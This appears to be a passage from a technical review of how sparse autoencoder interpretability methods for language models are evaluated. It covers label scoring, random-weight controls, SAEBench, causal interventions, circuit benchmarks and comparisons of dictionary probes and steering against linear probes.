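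In detection, the judge only has to say whether a latent fires somewhere in a passage. Fuzzing is a stricter test in which certain words are marked and the judge has to say whether the latent fired on those words. In the original version of simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the latent's value at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so the research group EleutherAI developed five techniques that need less in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One of them, intervention scoring, tests how well people or models can explain the change in output when someone alters a latent. It accounts for some latents that the other tests miss, presumably because the effects of these latents are easier to describe than the text that triggers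 them.

Synthesis, the reverse test that Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons, can show that a label is too broad, because much of the text written to fit such a label will not activate the latent.

### Why hard negatives matter

Suppose a latent fires only on the dates of contracts, as in "dated as of 3 March 2019". A language model labels it "legal text" because every example it read came from a contract. In a detection test, all 50 activating passages are legal, so the judge accepts them all. If one of the 50 random passages is also legal, the judge gets only that one wrong, and the label scores 0.99.

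Hard negatives are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. Suppose the researchers replace the random passages with 25 legal passages that contain no dates and 25 passages from letters and news reports that contain dates. The judge now wrongly accepts all 25 legal passages. The table compares three labels, assuming that five of the random passages contained a date.

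| Label | Score with random negatives | Score with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Dates | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Dates of contracts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fuzzing would also expose the error if the wrongly marked words came from the same contracts, because the label "legal text" fits "hereby" as well as it fits the date.

With random negatives, a gap of 0.01 between the scores of a wrong label and the right one is too small to notice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the labels of one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds, and calculated that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 to be distinguishable from noise. A dictionary whose labels were all too broad in this way could therefore be mistaken for one with perfect labels.

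A label can also be accurate but too general to distinguish one latent from another. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for checks on whether the same description fits unrelated latents, as "legal text" probably would in a large dictionary. The right negative examples depend on what the label describes. If the verb in a sentence changes but the tense does not, a latent for the past tense should keep firing, while a latent for the original verb should stop.

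### Models with random weights

Even an accurate label may reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), some had random embeddings too, and others were the original models before any training. As a control, they also fed the trained models noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 latents from each dictionary.

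For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

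Random networks can score well because they still respond to the same word in much the same way wherever it appears. A dictionary can then learn latents for single words, which are easy to label. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent fired on "papers", and Llama's label correctly named that word.

Heap and colleagues measured how tied each latent was to particular tokens by computing an entropy:

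H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random ones it tended to stay lower. High entropy isn't enough by itself, since latents from the noise control had it too, but only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with good label scores.

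Training therefore changed what the latents responded to, but the average label score did not reflect the change. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing extra from trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely report results from a random copy.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 on Llama 3 8B, each with one of three restrictions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. A frozen encoder keeps the random patterns that its latents respond to. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

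These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the city's language.

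| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

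The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen dictionary, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point w can be written as

0.8w + 0.6u

where training can choose u freely among the directions perpendicular to w. The latent can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Its encoder can learn freely as well. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.3, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

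Full training usually helped. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. But some gains were small. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.65 for probing raw coordinates of the residual stream at the same layer of Gemma. The frozen encoder did about as well, and full training added only 0.07. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail.

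### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can test dictionary learning on artificial data, where they know the correct features in advance. They choose the feature directions, add a few together to make each data point, and train a dictionary on these points. They then count how many of the original directions closely match a latent.

Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features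 and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the data equally well but recover very different numbers of features.

This was a severe test because when 20 random directions of equal strength are active in 100 dimensions, their overlaps add noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, to the reading along any other feature. Even along the true directions, about 40 absent features would have readings as strong as that of a typical present one. For 160 active directions out of 73,728 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives about five such absent features. The success of TopK didn't carry over to real activations either, since restricted TopK dictionaries on Gemma again scored close to the fully trained one.

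TopK also depends on a good choice of k. In the earlier experiment with 128 known features, its recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent. A likely reason is that a dictionary forced to use more latents than an input has features spreads the features across the extra latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that another method in the same experiment, which relies on assumptions about how often features occur, recovered 100 per cent when those assumptions covered the true frequencies and 3.9 per cent when they did not. For a real model, nobody knows the right k or the right frequencies.

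How researchers generate artificial data can determine which method performs better. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, simulated a model's readout, the step that turns its last activation into scores for possible outputs. Their readout stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. They trained TopK dictionaries on the stretched data and on the same data with the stretching undone. Undoing the stretching raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when they had created the features before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had created the features afterwards. Success on artificial data therefore carries over to a real model only if the model's features resemble the artificial ones.

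### SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for dictionaries of real models. Karvonen and colleagues used its eight tests to compare more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The dictionaries were of seven types and had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, later audited most of the tests. The last column shows his calculation of how far apart the scores of two single runs have to be for the difference to be reliable.

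| Test | What researchers do | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Measure how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Not given |
| Label scoring | Run the detection test | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Identify a known concept from one latent | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | Edit one fact about a thing without changing others | 0.004 |
| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter latent fails to fire | Not audited |
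| Unlearning | Suppress knowledge of hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete 10 latents to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete 50 latents for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work | 0.083 |

Reconstruction was a poor guide to performance on the other tests. On Gemma, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered when L0 was below 100, and Matryoshka scored lower than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated dictionaries. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two that delete latents. Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and label scores, but most types became worse at avoiding absorption and removing spurious correlations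 as they grew.

Chanin's audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka. When he deleted 500 latents at a time, scores on both deletion tests fell as dictionaries trained. On artificial data, with 10 latents deleted, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. At the same setting, scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. He advises against using either test, and excluding them reduces Matryoshka's wins from five to three.

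Most of the remaining tests can separate very different dictionaries but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including the standard one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable test of concepts was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The improvements claimed for new designs are usually small, so a single run of SAEBench will often be too noisy to confirm them.

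The rankings also depend on the language model. Matryoshka dictionaries had an advantage in removing spurious correlations on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia 160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues also scored published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The experiments with random weights used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and those with restricted dictionaries used models of up to 8 billion. Rankings that changed between 160 million and 2 billion parameters may change again at 70 billion.

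## Testing whether the mechanism found is the one the model uses

Researchers test whether a model uses a latent for a particular behaviour by changing an internal value while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This test can make a part the model relies on look useless, or a part it never uses seem to control the answer.

### What an intervention can show

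Ablation removes a part of the model, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average. If the behaviour disappears, the part was necessary for it, at least on those prompts and with the rest of the model intact. However, later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information.

Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activation on that prompt and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", the inserted activation was sufficient to switch the answer, given everything else the model had computed about the Colosseum.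 Patching from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt tests whether the component is necessary for "Paris".

Steering adds a direction to the activation or strengthens a latent, often far beyond its normal range. If strengthening a latent makes a model refuse requests, the later layers respond to the latent's direction. But the model may not use that direction when it refuses without steering. Steering is therefore only weak evidence of how the model normally produces a behavior, though it is good evidence that the direction can control that behavior.

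### Why a used part can look dispensable

Suppose part A normally supplies the answer, and part B takes over only when A is missing:

B = ReLU(1 − A)

output = A + B

Normally A is 1 and B is 0, so the whole output comes from A. If a researcher removes A, B rises to 1 and the output doesn't change, so A appears to contribute nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others that found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models.

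A researcher could find out what A does by removing it while holding B at its normal value of 0, or by removing both parts together. Either way, the output falls to 0. But the researcher has to know which other part to hold or remove, and a thousand candidate parts make almost 500,000 pairs. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the part.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

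Editing a dictionary's latents can also cause damage that has nothing to do with the edit. A dictionary writes an activation as h = b + Dz + e, where the columns of D are the latents' directions, z holds their strengths and e is the reconstruction error. If a researcher changes z to z′ and inserts the decoded result, b + Dz′, she has also deleted e. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit that keeps it:

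h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The second form follows because b + e = h − Dz. She multiplies the change in the latents by the decoder and adds the result to the original activation.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1), b is zero, and two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have strengths 1.8 and 0.4. The error is then (0.2, 0.6). Suppose also that the rest of the model outputs the first coordinate plus twice the second.

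| Edit | Activation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Remove first latent, keep error | (0.2, 1) | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Remove first latent, discard error | (0, 0.4) | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Change no latent, discard error | (1.8, 0.4) | 2.6 | −1.4 |

Discarding the error makes the latent look nearly 80 per cent more important than it is. The null edit in the last row measures the damage from reconstruction alone. She could subtract that damage in this example, but in a real model it interacts with the effect of editing the latent.

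Keeping the error can also understate a feature's importance. Here, 0.2 of the first coordinate remains after the feature is removed, because the dictionary underestimated that coordinate. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the edited activation may still be one the model never produces. To help check for this, researchers can compare the edit with random changes of the same size or use replacement values that occur naturally.

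### A patch that opens a new route

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which a patch works perfectly for the wrong reason. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes from the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

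Suppose x is 0, so the hidden values are (0, 0, 0), and we patch from a run with x = 2, where they are (2, 0, 2). The patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. That part is (1, 1, 0), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, the same as for the other input. Yet the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 0. The patch moved half of the difference in the first value, which the network ignores, into the second value, which the network normally never uses.

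Splitting the direction exposes the problem. Patching the first value alone leaves the output at 0, and so does patching the second alone.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave milk to" with "Mary", and it relies partly on the order of the two names to do so. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this order among the neurons of one MLP block, although earlier work had found no significant role for that block. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire block slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. That matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions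 have no effect on its output, and the search has many chances to include some of them in the direction it finds.

A direction trained on the residual stream did much better, reducing the preference by 140.7 per cent. Most of this effect remained after a similar split. Makelov and colleagues judged the direction faithful after further tests of the mechanism.

They acknowledge that the distinction is partly artificial in the tiny network, where rotating the axes turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. In a transformer, the rotation would have to mix separate components. Other researchers have replied that these effects can still be meaningful. The problem also applies to editing facts, because patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small change in the weights. If an edit makes a model misplace the Eiffel Tower, that doesn't prove the model stored the tower's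 location in the weights that were edited.

### When a part moves the answer more than the whole

Patching the whole residual stream at that position reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent, less than the single direction did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

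For example, suppose the output equals the second of two coordinates, and switching inputs changes the activation by (4, 1). Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along the diagonal adds (2.5, 2.5) and raises the output by 2.5, because it omits the rest of the change, (1.5, −1.5), which would have lowered the output by 1.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. The usual training objective rewards an ever larger effect. Just before the output, directions trained with it moved the answer further than patching the whole activation did, with medians for the models ranging from 1.6 to 3 times as far. When the researchers changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of patching the whole activation, the typical result was within about 3 per cent of that target. Most of the excess therefore came from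 the training objective rather than the network.

They also mapped earlier layers in six small models, where the effect of patching a trained direction exceeded that of patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the answer even though patching the whole activation, alone or with one other region, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small. Holding attention patterns fixed removed 58 per cent of the total excess, which suggests that many directions worked by increasing attention to the patched token.

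This comparison is useful and easy to run, but it measures only the size of an effect. It would have missed the misleading direction in the tiny network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole, and flagged the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful. An excess is a reason to discount the size of an effect, but it doesn't prove that the researchers found the wrong direction.

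### The right outputs from a different computation

A transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned the same solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder developed a latent that recognises p and outputs it whole:

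p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This is sparser, since one latent replaces three, but the original network doesn't treat p specially. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and no other latent is active. The latent gives the right answer on p. But if the second input drops from 1 to 0.9, all three outputs drop to 0.9, whereas in the original network only the second does.

Olah's partial remedy penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent. Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy this penalty without matching the original mechanism if its gradients were manipulated, and that an exact match may not be desirable in a model with superposition.

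Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the original model performs. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a two-layer network first computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then whether both are true. The transcoder learned to produce the final answer directly from its first-layer latents and left its second-layer latents unused. Its reconstruction was perfect, even though blocking the intermediate results breaks the original network.

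### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to match activations to a proposed algorithm, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it.

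The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer gives each input a different activation. Every layer must also have some activation that leads to each possible output, and the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers. A sufficiently flexible map can then, in effect, do the computing itself, by identifying the input from its activation, computing what the algorithm would do, and returning an activation that produces that answer.

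The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that one can be learned from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with the two names. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on test examples, even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. When the map is flexible, researchers therefore need a control with random weights as well as tests on new examples. Restricting the map to rotations helps, but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly.

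### Judging a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. Researchers judge it by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour on the task.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Removing any group of parts should then have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model.
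- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no part that it could do without.

In the earlier example, the circuit consisting only of A is faithful and minimal but incomplete. Removing A reduces the circuit's output to 0, but the full model still outputs 1 because B takes over.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks. It covers the name task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

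For circuits, they use the faithfulness ratio that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, and calculate it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. One of their two scores is the average distance between this ratio and 1, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7. This score favours small circuits that are faithful, but it doesn't test completeness.

The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several steps between two inputs. On Llama it scored 0.01 on the name task and 0.22 on the harder science questions, where lower is better. Patching connections one at a time measures each effect exactly, but it scored 0.49 on Qwen's name task, against the gradient method's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for patching, and testing connections separately also misses what happens when several change together.

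The other half of the benchmark is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, and it adds questions about cities. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Learned rotation | Raw coordinates | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
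| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

The raw coordinates, which Mueller and colleagues call "neurons", are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For both the coordinates and the latents, the team trained a mask to choose which ones to swap, so the comparison is fair, and the latents did worse. The rotation had an advantage because its directions were trained for the variable being tested. But the larger effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe would not be enough to score best on the city questions, since half of those tests require the answer to stay the same. No method convincingly located the carried digit, which these models may not compute.

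*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out unstable components improved circuits, and nonlinear maps substantially improved the scores for locating variables. Given the result of Sutter and colleagues, the gains from nonlinear maps are hard to interpret without controls on random networks.

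All of the benchmark's models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Evidence for models above 10 billion comes from separate studies, such as the neuron tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests just before the output of a 32-billion-parameter model.

### A minimum standard for large models

Suppose a team claims that when a 70-billion-parameter model is given a city and outputs the capital of its state, it does so by first computing which state the city is in, using a particular group of latents. A reader should expect at least the following.

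| Requirement | What the team does | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Chooses the latents on some states and wordings, then tests them on others | Yes |
| Matched controls | Repeats the swap with random latents of similar strength and with the whole activation; repeats any trained search on a random-weight copy | Partly; random-weight copies are less common |
| Error reported | States the reconstruction error, keeps it during edits and reports a null edit | Partly; null edits are less common |
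| Rival pathways tested | Tests the direct route from city to capital; removes the latents with later parts free to respond, then held fixed | No |
| Predictions registered | Publishes the expected answers and success rate before intervening | No |

The last column is a rough judgement from published work, not a count. Registering predictions in advance matters because researchers can choose among many layers, latents and strengths, and some combination will usually change the model's answer. A useful prediction might be that swapping "Texas" for "California" produces "Sacramento" on at least 70 per cent of 200 new prompts, and that random latents do so on fewer than 5 per cent. Such a prediction would also fit Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network, which includes using its mechanisms to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly address the problem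 by identifying choices they made after seeing results, such as leaving Gemma 2 out of some checks.

Most of these checks take little computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz's need at most five patched runs per pair of prompts at a given location, and no gradients. For 200 pairs of 50-token prompts, that is about 50,000 tokens, compared with the 400 million used to train the dictionaries in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example. Testing rival pathways takes more work because researchers must first identify them.

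## Whether the methods beat simpler tools, and how laboratories responded

In 2025 several teams tested whether dictionaries detect dangerous requests, or change a model's behaviour, better than simpler tools do, and found that the simpler tools usually performed better. An advantage on such tasks might make a dictionary worth training even if nobody can show that a model computes with its latents.

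### Detecting harmful requests

The best-known test came from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using weights fitted to labelled examples, and flags the request if the sum is high.

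The team trained on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to drop its refusals). To make the task harder, they also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used another 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless modifications that had not appeared in training.

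They expected dictionaries to do well on the new requests. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, so it may pick up accidents of the training data. A probe restricted to a few latents, each with roughly one meaning, seemed less likely to do so. But the linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new requests. The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of this gap.

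Some of the gap came from information that the dictionary had lost. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on the new ones. That fits the worry that reconstruction error matters most on unusual inputs.

Lost information may be only part of the explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. Or the dictionary may represent spurious patterns in the data as cleanly as it represents harm, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to rely on harm than on those patterns. Smith and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

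The comparison was also slightly biased against dictionaries, because the team had used one to clean the data, and the cleaning helped the linear probe too. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training.

The linear probe also requires less compute. At Gemma 2 9B's width of 3,584, it needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the encoder of a dictionary with 131,000 latents needs about 470 million.

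### A hundred and thirteen other tasks

Harmful intent could have been a bad task for dictionaries, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They built each dictionary probe by training a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers.

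The researchers imitated someone who just wants the best classifier. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations, kept whichever did best on a validation set, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with dictionary probes among the candidates. If dictionary probes had been better on even a few tasks, the average test AUC should have risen. With plenty of training data, a dictionary probe did best on the validation set in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly. A candidate can do best on validation data by luck, so adding one that is no better than the rest can lower the test score.

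A dictionary's latents are computed from the activation, so they cannot add information, only make a concept easier to learn. This should help most when training examples are few or misleading, and least when clean data is plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues tried as few as two training examples, and classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95 per cent. Adding dictionary probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting.

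They also mislabelled up to half of the training examples. In another experiment, they tested probes on data that differed from the training data, such as text in another language. Validation scores are unreliable in both cases, so they compared a single dictionary probe with logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. Logistic regression did better on average in both experiments.

The latents had labels, so the team could look for reasons. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Of the eight latents they examined for this task, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the altered test data by 0.024, so the irrelevant latents had reduced performance slightly.

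Some earlier studies had found that dictionaries helped with classification. The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a positive result on Gemma models in which the rival classifier used only the activation at the last token. Dictionary probes can use the whole text by taking each latent's highest value on any token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes use the whole text too, through learned attention over the tokens, the apparent advantage of dictionaries shrank. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once the team had looked hard for a strong baseline, although the researchers had wanted dictionaries to win.

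### Steering

A probe only reads activations. To steer, a researcher changes them while the model writes:

x′ = x + α m v

where v is the direction of a latent, m is typically the latent's highest observed value and α sets the strength. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether this makes a model bring a concept such as cake into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

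3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. Any grade of 0 makes the overall score 0, so fluent text about cake scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. Smith and colleagues say that negative results for dictionaries, including AxBench, influenced their thinking.

CLaS-Bench tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language, which is easier to judge. The simple method adds the difference between average activations for different languages to the residual stream. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance, while a version based on average differences between SAE latents scored 42.3.

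It is tempting to conclude that the dictionary lost half of what matters. Write each activation as b + Dz + e, as before, where Dz is the dictionary's contribution and e the reconstruction error. The difference between the averages for languages A and B is then

D(z̄_A − z̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

The 42-point gap is good evidence that one complete procedure beat another, but much weaker evidence about dictionaries themselves. The reported results come from layer 20 for the simple method and layer 25 for the dictionary. The two methods also differed in which layers were available to them and in how the researchers selected the settings. If both methods worked at the same layer and the dictionary version kept every latent, the two steering directions would differ only by the error term, and the gap in scores would measure that term's contribution.

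### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

Researchers have put a great deal of work into making latents easier to interpret, partly in the hope that they would then be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each. They trained five types at six levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each dictionary they scored the labels of 1,000 latents with SAEBench's detection test, and measured how well 100 of those latents steered, using the AxBench score. They then took every pair of dictionaries and checked whether the one with better labels also steered better. Leaving ties aside, their measure of agreement is

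τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The result was a τ of 0.30, meaning about 65 per cent of pairs agreed, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. There was no reliable correlation at an L0 above 500.

Many latents barely affect the output when strengthened, however clear their labels. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by their effect on the output. They strengthened one latent at a time, measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, and kept the latents that changed it most in either direction. Selecting latents this way improved steering scores by 53 per cent on average over the best existing method. Among the selected latents, the rank correlation (τ) between an autoencoder's interpretability and its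 steering performance was about 0.

So more readable dictionaries steer slightly better overall, but readability doesn't help find the latents that steer best. I would not read the zero too literally, because the second comparison ranks dictionaries by how much the selection improved their steering, and a dictionary that already steered well had less room to improve.

The label scores are also crude because they give every latent equal weight, however often it fires. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme dictionary in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of words, while a few unreadable ones fire constantly and do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average label score would still be excellent, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

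### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers know the target in advance, whether it is harmful intent, basketball or French. They can usually collect examples of it and train a probe on them. Someone who does not yet know what to look for has nothing to label, so they cannot train a probe. A dictionary is trained without labels, so it can contain a latent for something nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that dictionaries are useful for discovery, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can support exploration beyond any task fixed in advance.

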